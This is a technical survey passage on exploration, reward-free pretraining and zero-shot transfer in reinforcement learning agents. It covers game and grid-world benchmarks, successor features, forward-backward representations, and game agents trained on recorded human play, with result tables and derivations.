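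Parisi and colleagues also tested C-BET in Habitat, which simulates movement through three-dimensional scans of real rooms. After training for 2 million steps in one apartment, the agents explored seven unfamiliar scenes without further training. C-BET agents visited more than twice as many places as agents trained with the other rewards. In many scenes, those other agents covered less ground than a random policy. The agents had no task in Habitat, so the experiment shows only that a way of exploring transferred to new scenes.

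The MiniGrid tasks suit C-BET because all ten require the agent to open doors, and eight also require it to pick up a key to unlock a door. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that exploring could slow learning when the task's goal has little to do with rare changes, or when some objects are dangerous. They suggest gradually reducing the frozen policy's influence in such cases. They did not pre-train agents on another task's reward, so their experiments don't show whether pre-training without a score is better than pre-training with one.

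### Testing both kinds of agent on generated levels

Procgen makes a more direct comparison possible. OpenAI researchers introduced it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) as a set of 16 games with levels generated by a program. Levels differ in their layout, their graphics, and where and when objects appear. In the standard test, described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a separate agent trains on each game. In the easy version, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, then plays levels drawn from the game's full range. The controls and scoring stay the same.

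In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained some agents on the score and others to cover as much of each level as possible. The coverage agents' reward, which resembles the one in APT, was the logarithm of the distance between the current frame and its second-closest match earlier in the same game. These agents also had a memory to help them avoid places they had already visited. The table shows how far each kind of agent's own reward fell on unfamiliar levels, as a percentage of its reward on the 200 training levels.

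| Game | Trained for coverage | Trained on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The coverage agents had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja. The size of the difference is less certain, because the percentages measure different rewards. Multiplying all pixel values by ten would add a constant to the coverage reward at every step, which would change its percentage without changing what the agent does. The paper's appendix also gives a gap of 7.7% for coverage in Maze, and between 13% and 20% when the reward used a closer or more distant match, all well below 38.8%.

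A gap can also be small because an agent plays badly everywhere. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) note in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a random policy has no gap. In Maze, the coverage agents achieved over 90% of the coverage reward of a hand-written rule that explores by following the wall, so poor play doesn't explain the result there.

### Why a route is easier to memorise than a tour

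In Maze, a score-trained agent can learn to recognise each of the 200 training levels and follow a memorised route to the goal, which doesn't help it in a new maze. Zisselman and colleagues showed this kind of memorisation by hiding the walls and the goal, so that the agent saw only its own position. An agent with memory still reached the goal 85% of the time in its 128 training mazes, because it could work out from its own movements which maze it was in. In new mazes it did about as well as a random policy.

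Covering a whole maze takes many more decisions than reaching one cell, so memorising a full tour of every training maze would be much harder. Following the wall is a simple alternative that also works in new mazes. Coverage training therefore makes a general rule easier to learn relative to memorisation, though memorisation is still possible.

Zisselman and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a policy that maximises coverage should contain no information about the rewards in the training levels, because it doesn't depend on where the points are. Limiting the information a policy contains about its training data limits how much worse it can be expected to do on new data. In practice, the coverage policy wasn't fully independent of the rewards. Reaching the goal in Maze ends the game and stops the coverage reward, so the agents learned to avoid it.

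This reasoning applies only to the reward, not to other differences between levels. A coverage agent could still memorise walls or enemy movements, and Zisselman and colleagues leave open whether such agents are less sensitive to changes in dynamics. The argument also explains only why exploration carries over, and an agent that explores an unfamiliar maze while avoiding the goal still can't complete it.

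### Exploring when the score-trained agents disagree

Zisselman and colleagues combined the coverage agent with ten score-trained agents in a method called ExpGen. If enough of the ten choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise the coverage agent takes over for a short, random number of steps, which is meant to lead to a place where the others agree. The table gives average scores on unfamiliar levels. PPO is the ordinary score-trained agent, and IDAAC is a variant designed to ignore irrelevant visual details.

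| Game | PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Exploration helped most in Maze and Heist, where the agent has to find keys to open locks. In BigFish and Plunder, ignoring irrelevant details helped far more, and adding exploration to IDAAC made little difference. The number of agents that had to agree also varied by game. In five games, only one of the ten agents had to agree, which in effect switched exploration off.

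Learned exploration was important to the Maze result. When the researchers replaced the coverage agent with random actions, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.2. Training a single agent on a mixture of coverage and score improved on PPO but did worse than ExpGen. ExpGen still depends on the score, because the ten agents that find the goal trained on it. Zisselman and colleagues point out that exploring during play can be dangerous where one wrong action does lasting damage.

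### Exploring more while learning the score

Exploration can also help an agent trained with a score to generalise, by giving it more varied experience. Jiang and colleagues showed this on a grid of 25 cells. During training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach a goal in a neighbouring corner. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agent earned 2 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.04 for every other step.

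One agent usually took the action it rated best and occasionally a random one. Another gave a bonus to actions it had rarely tried in each cell. Both quickly learned the training route, but only the second reliably found the best route from the new corner. The first had too little experience of the cells it needed in the test. The difference can't come from how a neural network interprets images, because each agent stored a separate value for every cell and action.

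For image-based games, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE, which trains several value networks and gives a bonus to actions on which their estimates differ. The bonus is meant to reflect only epistemic uncertainty, not the uncertainty from similar frames in different levels leading to different scores. On unfamiliar Procgen levels, EDE's median score, adjusted for each game's range, was almost three times that of the algorithm it builds on.

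In Crafter, the researchers changed only the exploration method of Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and raised its score after 1 million steps from 4.3 to 11.7. Walker and colleagues' best agent reached 16.4 on the same measure, but only after 150 million steps of training without reward.

EDE agents received the score throughout training, so these results support exploration but not training without a score. In *Explore-Go* (2024), a related approach, the agent explores at the start of every training game, so it learns from a wider range of situations.

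### Practising on self-imposed goals

An agent that explores well may still be slow to exploit a reward once it finds one. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained agents to explore well and exploit rewards quickly, using a method called ULEE in which agents practise on goals that the training system invents.

1. A *goal-search policy* plays two games in a new environment. The system records every fifteenth state it visits as a possible goal.
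2. A *difficulty predictor* estimates how often the main policy would still fail at each goal after practising it.
3. The system picks a goal at random from those with an estimated failure rate between 10% and 90%.
4. The main policy attempts this goal over many consecutive games and receives a reward whenever it succeeds.
5. The results of its last five games train the difficulty predictor. The goal-search policy then trains to reach states that the predictor considers difficult.

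If the main policy reaches a goal in three of its last five games, the measured failure rate is 40%, and the goal is suitable for practice. A goal that it reaches every time is too easy. Measuring difficulty after practice keeps goals that the agent fails at first but can learn to reach.

ULEE uses *meta-learning*, in which the agent learns how to learn. The main policy keeps its recent observations, actions and rewards in memory from one game to the next. Training maximises its total reward over the whole series, so the policy does better if it explores in the early games and then returns to whatever worked. The agent can later adapt to a new task through this memory, without changing its network weights.

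Pappalardo tested ULEE in XLand-MiniGrid, where each world has its own goal and sometimes its own rules about how objects interact. For instance, holding one object may turn it into another, and the goal may be to place two objects side by side. The agent isn't told the goal or the rules, and earns a reward only when it succeeds. It practised for 5 billion steps without these rewards, and the goal-search policy used another 1.25 billion. The tests used goals and rules from a set of 100,000 combinations that had not appeared during practice.

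Within 20 games, ULEE agents reached more than twice as many of the new goals as random agents or agents pre-trained with DIAYN, a method that learns distinct skills much as VISR does. Their average reward rose up to threefold over 30 games. But in two of the three sets of worlds, the agents earned nothing on 60% of the tasks.

ULEE agents also stayed ahead of agents trained from scratch during up to 1 billion steps of further training on 2,048 new tasks. In a separate test, Pappalardo meta-trained agents for 5 billion steps on the real rewards of the practice worlds. Throughout this training, agents that started from ULEE did better on new tasks than those that started from scratch. But the ULEE agents had billions more steps of experience, so the comparison doesn't show that invented goals are better practice than real rewards for the same amount of play.

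The result depends on how the system describes a goal. One version counts the objects of each kind on the grid, so it treats any state with the same counts as the goal as a success. Another requires the agent's position and the exact arrangement of the grid to match the goal. Pappalardo moved agents trained with each version to standard MiniGrid tasks and measured their average reward after 20 games of adaptation.

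| Task | Random actions | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, exact arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Pass through locked rooms | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Object-count goals prepared agents much better than exact-arrangement goals for tasks with doors and keys, probably because changing the counts requires acting on objects. Exact-arrangement goals gave a higher average in the empty room, where the whole task is to reach a particular position, though results varied widely between runs. The designer no longer has to write a reward for each task, but the choice of goal description still favours some tasks over others.

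### How similar the environments were

All of these experiments kept a good deal of the source environment in the target.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues, MiniGrid | Task, layout and some interactions | Controls and most types of object |
| Parisi and colleagues, Habitat | Rooms, furniture and lighting | Controls and way of moving |
| Zisselman and colleagues, Procgen | Level | Game, controls and scoring |
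| Jiang and colleagues, small grid | Starting cell | Everything else |
| Jiang and colleagues, Procgen | Level | Game, controls and scoring |
| Pappalardo, XLand-MiniGrid | Goal, rules and objects | Controls, grid size and number of rooms |
| Pappalardo, standard MiniGrid tasks | Goal and layout | Controls and way of displaying objects |

Agents had to discover a new reward only in the grid worlds, which share a small set of objects such as keys and doors. The Procgen agents were tested on new levels with the same scoring. All 16 Procgen games use the same set of actions, but the standard test trains a separate agent for each game, so it doesn't measure transfer between games. None of these researchers moved an agent between unrelated commercial games, where the same button might make a character jump in one and fire in the other.

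## One agent for any reward in a fixed environment

Transfer is easiest when the environment stays the same and the agent receives a full description of the new reward, as in the more specialised sense of "zero-shot". In principle, the agent can then prepare for every scoring system at once. Researchers have proved more about this kind of transfer than about the others, but it covers only changes to the scoring. Most methods build on successor features, which VISR used to adapt to Atari scores.

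### Separating events from points

Suppose a list of features $\phi$ describes each step of the game and, as in VISR, the reward is a weighted sum of those features:

$$r = \phi \cdot w = \phi_1 w_1 + \phi_2 w_2 + \dots$$

The weights $w$ are the same on every step, so they can move outside the sum of discounted rewards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \phi_t \cdot w\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\right] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s) \cdot w$$

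The list $\psi^\pi(s)$ holds the policy's successor features, the expected discounted totals of each feature from state $s$ onwards. The agent can learn them with the same algorithms used to learn values, with features in place of points. If the points change, only $w$ changes, and the agent can compute the policy's new value with a little arithmetic.

In the five-cell corridor, let one feature be 1 when the agent enters the left end and another be 1 when it enters the right end. From the middle, the policy "go left" reaches the left end on the second step, so its successor features are (0.9, 0), while those of "go right" are (0, 0.9). If the left end is worth 1 point and the right end 3, the weights are (1, 3), so going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 2.7. The agent goes right without any practice under the new rules.

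### Combining old policies

The agent doesn't have to follow one stored policy all the way. Like VISR, it can choose the action with the highest value under any stored policy, afresh in each state. The name for this is *generalised policy improvement*:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s, a) \cdot w$$

Here $\psi^{\pi_i}(s, a)$ holds the successor features of taking action $a$ once and following policy $\pi_i$ afterwards.

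Suppose the right end is worth only 1.1 points. From the middle, going right is still better (0.99 against 0.9), but from cell 2, going left is better (1 against 0.89) because the left end is much closer. The agent therefore goes left from cell 2 and right from cells 3 and 4. This is the best policy for these points, although neither stored policy does this.

Di Ventura and colleagues explain that the combined policy does at least as well as every stored one if the successor features are accurate. They also bound how far it can fall short of the best policy. The bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has an optimal policy, with any part of the reward that the weighted sum cannot reproduce, and with errors in the learned successor features.

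None of this requires training without a score. Two ordinary agents, each trained on a prize at a different end of the corridor, would have supplied the same two policies. But the agent must have learned successor features for those policies, and the features must describe the events that earn points under the new rules.

### A reward that the features miss

Now give the agent a point each time it enters cell 3, and nothing for the ends. Both features are 0 whenever it earns this point, so the best-fitting weights are (0, 0) and every action appears worthless. In fact the agent could step back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, which is worth

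$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 4.74$$

Adding a third feature, for entering cell 3, solves the problem with the same two policies. From cell 3, stepping left and then following "go right" leads back into cell 3, which is worth 0.9. Heading straight for either end earns nothing, so the agent steps left. In cell 2 it compares the actions again and steps right, back into cell 3. There it faces the same choice, so it keeps going back and forth and earns the full 4.74.

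### A feature for every state

One way to avoid missing a reward is to give every state its own feature. The successor features then record how often the agent will arrive in each state, with later arrivals discounted. Going left from the middle of the corridor gives entries of 1 for cell 2, 0.9 for cell 1 and 0 for the rest. The *successor measure* extends this idea to environments with continuous states, such as the positions of a robot's joints.

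A complete table would need an entry for every pair of states and every policy. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed a compressed version, the *forward-backward representation* (FB). It uses two networks that each output a list of $d$ numbers. The forward network $F(s, a, z)$ describes where the agent is heading if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi_z$. The backward network $B(x)$ describes how an agent can get to state $x$. Training makes their product large when the policy will soon and often arrive in $x$:

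$$F(s, a, z) \cdot B(x) \approx \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s, a, x)}{\rho(x)}$$

Here $M$ is the successor measure and $\rho(x)$ is the share of the recorded experience spent in $x$. To find the value of a policy for a new reward $r$, the agent would multiply the arrivals in each state by the reward there and add up the results. Because $F$ doesn't depend on $x$, it comes outside that sum, leaving

$$Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) \cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\left[r(x)\, B(x)\right]$$

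$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the policy. The *task vector* $z_r$ is an average of the backward vectors weighted by reward. If 2% of the recorded states earn 5 points and their backward vectors average (2, −1), the task vector is $0.02 \times 5 \times (2, -1) = (0.2, -0.1)$.

Each policy is labeled by a task vector $z$, and policy $\pi_z$ always takes the action with the largest $F(s, a, z) \cdot z$. When $z$ equals $z_r$, that product is the policy's own value for the new reward, so no change of action could improve the policy, which means it is optimal. The same short list of numbers, $z_r$, therefore describes the reward and selects the policy for it.

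In the form that Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, use, training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a random task vector $z$.
2. It picks a recorded step, in which action $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$, and an unrelated recorded state $x$.
3. Policy $\pi_z$ chooses an action $a'$ in $s'$.
4. The program moves $F(s, a, z) \cdot B(x)$ towards $\gamma F(s', a', z) \cdot B(x)$, because whatever the agent can reach from $s'$ it can also reach from $s$, one step later.
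5. It raises $F(s, a, z) \cdot B(s')$, because the agent has just arrived in $s'$.

This procedure doesn't use the game's score, but each random task vector amounts to an invented reward, so Di Ventura and colleagues class FB as pseudo reward-free. Researchers call models like FB, which hold policies for a large family of rewards, *behavioural foundation models*.

### How strong the guarantee is

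Touati and Ollivier proved that if training is perfect, the policy for $z_r$ is optimal for any bounded reward. For imperfect training, let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in $F \cdot B$, from whichever state and action the agent starts. The policy's value then falls short of the best by at most

$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\, r_{\max}}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, an error of 0.01 could cost up to 3 points out of a possible 100. That is a demanding standard, because the quantity that the networks approximate averages 100, so an error of 0.01 is one part in 10,000.

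Perfect training also requires very long vectors. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, showed that $d$ must be at least the number of combinations of state and action. A grid with 104 positions and four actions needs 416 numbers, and an environment with continuous states needs infinitely many. With any shorter vector, the error in the estimated best value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. The earlier theorem still holds, but it assumes a small training error, which a network of practical size cannot achieve for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier had already noted that FB treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero, just as the two-feature agent did with the point in cell 3.

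Training may also fail to converge. The forward network describes where the policies lead, but the policies depend on the forward network, so each keeps changing the other's target. Zheng and colleagues found that the usual proof of convergence for value learning doesn't apply. They also derived a test for the forward network, based on the fact that doubling every reward and adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged in a game without an end. A perfect forward network should therefore give the same output for both rewards. In small examples, FB had difficulty converging.

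Their alternative, one-step FB, learns only where the policy that produced the recordings leads. Given a new reward, it takes the action that would be best if the agent then carried on as in the recordings. Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 24% in zero-shot performance over ten simulated control domains. One-step FB is more stable, but it gives up the optimality guarantee. If the recorded agent often fell off a narrow bridge, for example, one-step FB will undervalue the bridge for an agent that could cross it safely.

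Touati and Ollivier tested FB on mazes, a simulated robot arm and one Atari game, Ms. Pac-Man. In the game, they let $B$ describe only Ms. Pac-Man's position. The agent could then adapt to any reward that depends on where she is, such as reaching one corner while avoiding certain corridors. The game's own score also depends on which pellets are left and whether the ghosts are edible, so this agent couldn't represent that score.

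### How much exploration any reward requires

FB learns from recordings and doesn't itself ensure that they cover the environment. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and colleagues, 2020) proves that reward-free exploration can collect enough data, and gives the amount of experience required. Its algorithm learns, for each state, a policy that gets there as often as possible, then collects data with a mixture of these policies. It ignores states that no policy can reach with meaningful probability, since they hardly affect any policy's value.

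Leaving aside logarithms and a power of $H$, the algorithm needs about

$$\frac{S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

games for a planner to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, whatever the reward. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the $S^2$.

For a single known reward, the exploration needed grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$. In the grid with 104 positions, preparing for every reward takes roughly a hundred times as much exploration as preparing for one. An agent that knows the reward only has to learn how good the next state will be on average, while an agent that doesn't must learn how likely each next state is, because any of them might turn out to be worth points.

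The proof requires recording every state separately, which is infeasible on Atari because the console's 128 bytes of memory allow $2^{1024}$ configurations.

### What a set of skills leaves out

VISR and similar methods learn a collection of distinguishable behaviours, or skills, so that one of them might suit the eventual reward. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) examined whether one does. They assume a finite number of states and rewards that depend only on the state.

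Each policy can be represented by the share of discounted time it spends in each state. Plotted as points, the shares that policies can achieve form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. A reward assigns a value to time in each state, so some corner always earns the most. To cover every reward, a collection of skills would need one for each corner that earns the most under some reward.

The skill-discovery methods they analyse maximise *mutual information*, which is how much the agent's state reveals about which skill it is using. Even with perfect training, these methods produce at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the shape can have many more corners. With three states, for instance, the shape is a polygon that may have four or more corners, but the methods find at most three skills. For some rewards, the best policy is therefore missing from the collection.

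Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average behaviour of the learned skills is the best starting point for further adaptation if an adversary chooses the reward. This result depends on a model that penalises adaptation by the information-theoretic distance between the shares of time the agent spends in each state before and after adapting. Skill discovery can therefore be good preparation for fine-tuning, even though it can't guarantee a ready-made policy for every score.

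### Choosing and keeping useful features

Because short vectors can't represent every reward, the choice of features determines which rewards an agent can handle. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to learn features by predicting the features of the next few states. As training continued, the features of different states became more alike. Features that are nearly the same are easy to predict, but they can't express a reward that distinguishes one state from another. Adding a penalty for similarity kept the features varied. The resulting agents matched or outperformed more complicated methods, and they still worked when trained on recordings that covered little of the environment, where earlier methods did poorly.

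Di Ventura and colleagues compared several approaches in the 104-position grid, which is small enough for them to calculate every error exactly. Successor features with generalised policy improvement could represent more rewards as $d$ grew, but a fixed number of stored policies then covered less of the larger range of tasks. FB made no separate error in representing the reward, but its compressed table of visits was inaccurate, especially when $d$ was small. The total errors were similar, so no approach had a clear advantage.

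### When least squares misses the prize

An agent with good features and policies can still perform badly if it calculates the wrong task vector. With successor features, the usual method is *least squares*, which finds the weights that minimise the average squared error between predicted and actual rewards. FB's weighted average gives the same answer when training has normalised the backward vectors. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that least squares is the wrong objective because most recorded states may have little to do with the reward.

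Suppose the recordings contain eight moments in a hall, where the agent earns 1 point per step, and one in a vault, where it earns 3. There is only one feature, with a value of 1 in the hall and 0.5 in the vault. The least-squares weight is

$$w = \frac{8 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3}{8 \times 1^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{9.5}{8.25} \approx 1.15$$

This predicts 1.15 points for the hall and 0.58 for the vault, so the agent stays in the hall. With a weight of −1, the predictions are −1 for the hall and −0.5 for the vault. Both are badly wrong, but the vault now ranks above the hall, so in a game without an end the agent would go there.

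Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares solution and divides the recorded states into high-reward and low-reward groups. It then adjusts the task vector to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of the two groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the least-squares predictions. The adjustment takes about a second and leaves the networks unchanged.

The tests of BLS used OGBench, where a four-legged robot walks through mazes and a robot arm manipulates objects. Agents observed either measurements of the robot's body and surroundings or camera images. They learned from recordings without rewards, then received rewards for reaching goals. The table gives average success rates over nine tasks for five ways of learning features.

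| Features and what they capture | Measurements, least squares | Measurements, BLS | Images, least squares | Images, BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian: which states are neighbours | 13.0% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| ICVF: values for many possible intentions | 25.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| HILP: travel time between states | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| FB: long-run visits | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
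| TD-JEPA: predicted future features | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. Using measurements, FB with BLS reached the goal in 89% of attempts in one medium-sized maze but succeeded in only 3% of attempts at a task with two cubes. A theorem about every reward therefore doesn't rule out failure in most attempts at a particular task.

Training an agent specifically to reach goals didn't help much on these tasks. An agent with HILP features that was trained this way and given each goal directly succeeded in 37.7% of attempts, compared with 39.1% for the general agent using BLS. On tasks with more graduated rewards, BLS outperformed least squares in 18 of 20 simulated control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, though usually by a smaller margin than on the goal-reaching tasks.

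In one maze, increasing HILP's features from 50 to 500 while keeping the number of labelled states constant reduced the success rate from 74% to 9% with least squares, and from 88% to 80% with BLS. More features can represent more rewards, but the agent also has to estimate more weights from the same data.

Tu and colleagues describe the link between a better ranking and a better policy in BLS as an empirical observation, without a proof. The best penalty strength also depends on how rare rewards are, so the method isn't entirely independent of the task. Asadulaev and colleagues proposed a different correction, which weights the recorded states by how often the candidate policy would visit them. They report improvements on humanoid, control and OGBench tasks. In Tu and colleagues' OGBench comparison, this correction did much better than least squares on some manipulation tasks but worse in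 most mazes, and the averages were almost equal (40.2% and 40.8%).

### Finding the reward by playing

Least squares and BLS both need states labelled with rewards, so they have the same difficulty as Plan2Explore in games that show points only when the agent earns them. Touati and Ollivier suggest running the exploration policy again to collect rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) instead uses the model's own policies to look for them.

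At every step, their program makes a least-squares estimate $\hat{w}$ of the reward weights from the points so far. It then chooses the task vector $z$ with the highest value of

$$\psi(s; z) \cdot \hat{w} + \sqrt{\beta}\; \lVert \psi(s; z) \rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

The expression is the sum of the points policy $\pi_z$ is likely to earn and a bonus for visiting features whose worth is uncertain. The matrix $V$ records which features the agent has already experienced, and $\beta$ sets how much exploring matters. If each feature marks one region of the map, $V$ counts visits to each region. Suppose one policy would spend 4 discounted steps in a region the agent has visited 16 times, and another would spend 4 in a region it has visited once. Without $\beta$ and a small constant, the bonuses are $4/\sqrt{16} = 1$ and $4/\sqrt{1} = 4$.

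Bagot and colleagues tested this on a 9 by 9 grid with nine features, using ten random rewards with added noise. The agent could carry out the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps. Labelling every position in advance would have taken 81 samples, so finding the reward by playing did not take many more.

The test favoured the method in two ways. The rewards were exact weighted sums of the agent's features, and the researchers reduced $\beta$ to zero by step 150, so the agent didn't have to decide when to stop exploring. Because each feature covered a whole region, the agent had no reason to visit the far corner of a region it had already entered. If a game's only points were in such a corner, the agent might never find them. Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't proceed if the features don't encode the reward.

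Searching for the reward is closer to what an agent faces in an unfamiliar game, although the agent here still knows the dynamics.

### When the dynamics change

A policy's successor features depend on the rules of movement as well as on the policy. If a wall appears across the corridor, "go right" no longer reaches the right end, and its old successor features of (0, 0.9) are wrong whatever the points are.

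In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied rewards and dynamics separately in a game called ColorGrid. Each square has its own reward, and the agent must find the best square and stay there. The researchers can shuffle the squares so that any two may become neighbours, which gives $81!$ possible layouts for a 9 by 9 grid. They compared behavioural foundation models with a meta-learning agent that had trained on rewards, and gave both six attempts at each task.

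In a single layout, the behavioural foundation models adapted to new rewards without having trained on any rewards. The meta-learning agent had to train on many different rewards before it did well on unfamiliar ones. This direct comparison favours training without rewards when only the reward changes and few training rewards are available. It measures how well each agent generalised, not which earned more reward overall, and Grigsby and colleagues say their use of fixed recordings was slightly unfair to the meta-learning agent.

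The behavioural foundation models failed when trained on several layouts. The task vector describes the reward but not the layout, so the network learned one average policy for all of them, which is little use when one layout requires going left and another requires going right.

To address this, Grigsby and colleagues added a network that infers the current dynamics from the agent's recent observations and actions. It learns by predicting what will happen next and which action the agent took, so it needs no rewards either. The policy receives the network's output alongside the task vector. Adding the network restored adaptation in ColorGrid, and performance on new layouts improved as the number of training tasks grew.

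They also tested a simulated humanoid that had to imitate recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. The table shows the error in its joint positions, where lower is better.

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with inferred dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

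Varied training made the humanoid more robust but less accurate in familiar conditions, and inferring the dynamics recovered most of the lost accuracy. The humanoid's body and controls stayed the same, so the changes were more like a new variant of a game than a different game. Grigsby and colleagues' complete method, MetaBFM, also trains on whatever rewards are available. They report that it can match ordinary meta-learning on familiar kinds of reward and adapt to rewards outside the training set.

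## Game agents trained on recordings of human play

Behavioural foundation models use recordings of play only to learn where actions lead. An agent can also learn without a score by copying the recorded player's actions. People have posted so much gameplay footage that a single network can now learn from hundreds of games. NVIDIA, ByteDance and Google DeepMind have each built such an agent and tested it on games outside its training data.

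### Copying actions

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats play as a prediction problem. The network sees the frames up to some moment and gives a probability to each action that the player might take next. Training raises the probability of the action that the player did take, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the frame at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the player's action. If the player jumped and the network gave jumping a probability of 0.2, that step adds 1.61 to the total. At a probability of 0.8, it adds only 0.22. The score doesn't appear in the formula, and the agent doesn't have to find any points by exploring.

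When the agent plays for itself, one error can lead to others. If it makes ten decisions a second and gets 1% of them wrong, it has a 63% chance of making an error within ten seconds. An error can take it somewhere the human players rarely went, such as a corner facing the wall, where it has few examples to copy and is more likely to make another error. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, found failures consistent with this in the first-person shooter Quake.

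A network can also predict well without learning to play. In the recordings behind ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025), over 90% of actions repeated the previous one, so a network could be right most of the time by always repeating the last action. The researchers therefore halved the weight of each further repetition, so that four steps of holding the same key count as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Overall prediction accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, but accuracy on steps where the action changed rose from 12% to 39%, and success in combat tasks rose from 15% to 22%.

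### When nobody recorded the buttons

Most online videos show the game but not the player's key presses. Researchers can infer these from the surrounding frames with an inverse dynamics model, which Pathak and colleagues' curious agent also used. If the view turns left, the player probably moved the mouse left. Predicting that turn in advance is much harder because it depends on what the player wants.

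In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used this approach at OpenAI to train a Minecraft agent. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of play with recorded inputs, used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and cloned the labelled play. The agent made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the people they had hired. After more cloning on videos of the early game, they trained the agent with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and it made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people. An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward. The researchers also had to penalise the agent for departing too far from its cloned policy, because it otherwise forgot later skills while practising earlier ones.

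### NitroGen: a thousand games and no instructions

Some players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such videos. Their program finds the gamepad by matching frames against about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joysticks. The network read 96% of button states correctly in a test against recorded inputs. The researchers masked the gamepad so that the agent couldn't read the button presses and joystick positions from the screen, and removed stretches with little input. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

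NitroGen predicts the next 16 actions from a single frame. It receives no instructions and is trained without rewards. To test it without a common score, the researchers defined 30 tasks, such as beating a boss or reaching a location, in ten commercial games, and people judged whether the agent succeeded. The researchers chose tasks where the opening screen gives enough context to prompt the right behaviour, so an agent can succeed by doing what players usually do there. The training data may also have included parts of these games.

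To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of the agent's pre-training and then fine-tuned the agent on recordings of that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings. They ran this test for two games.

| Game and tasks | Relative gain from pre-training |
|---|---|
| Roguelike seen from above, average | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game, average | 25% |
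| Same role-playing game, 30 hours of recordings: combat | 52% |
| Same, navigation | 25% |
| Same, tasks specific to the game | 5% |

The gains are relative, so an increase from 40% to 44% of a task completed would count as 10%. Both networks were trained on recordings of people playing the new game, so the test measures how much pre-training helps an agent learn from new recordings, not whether the agent could work out an unfamiliar goal on its own.

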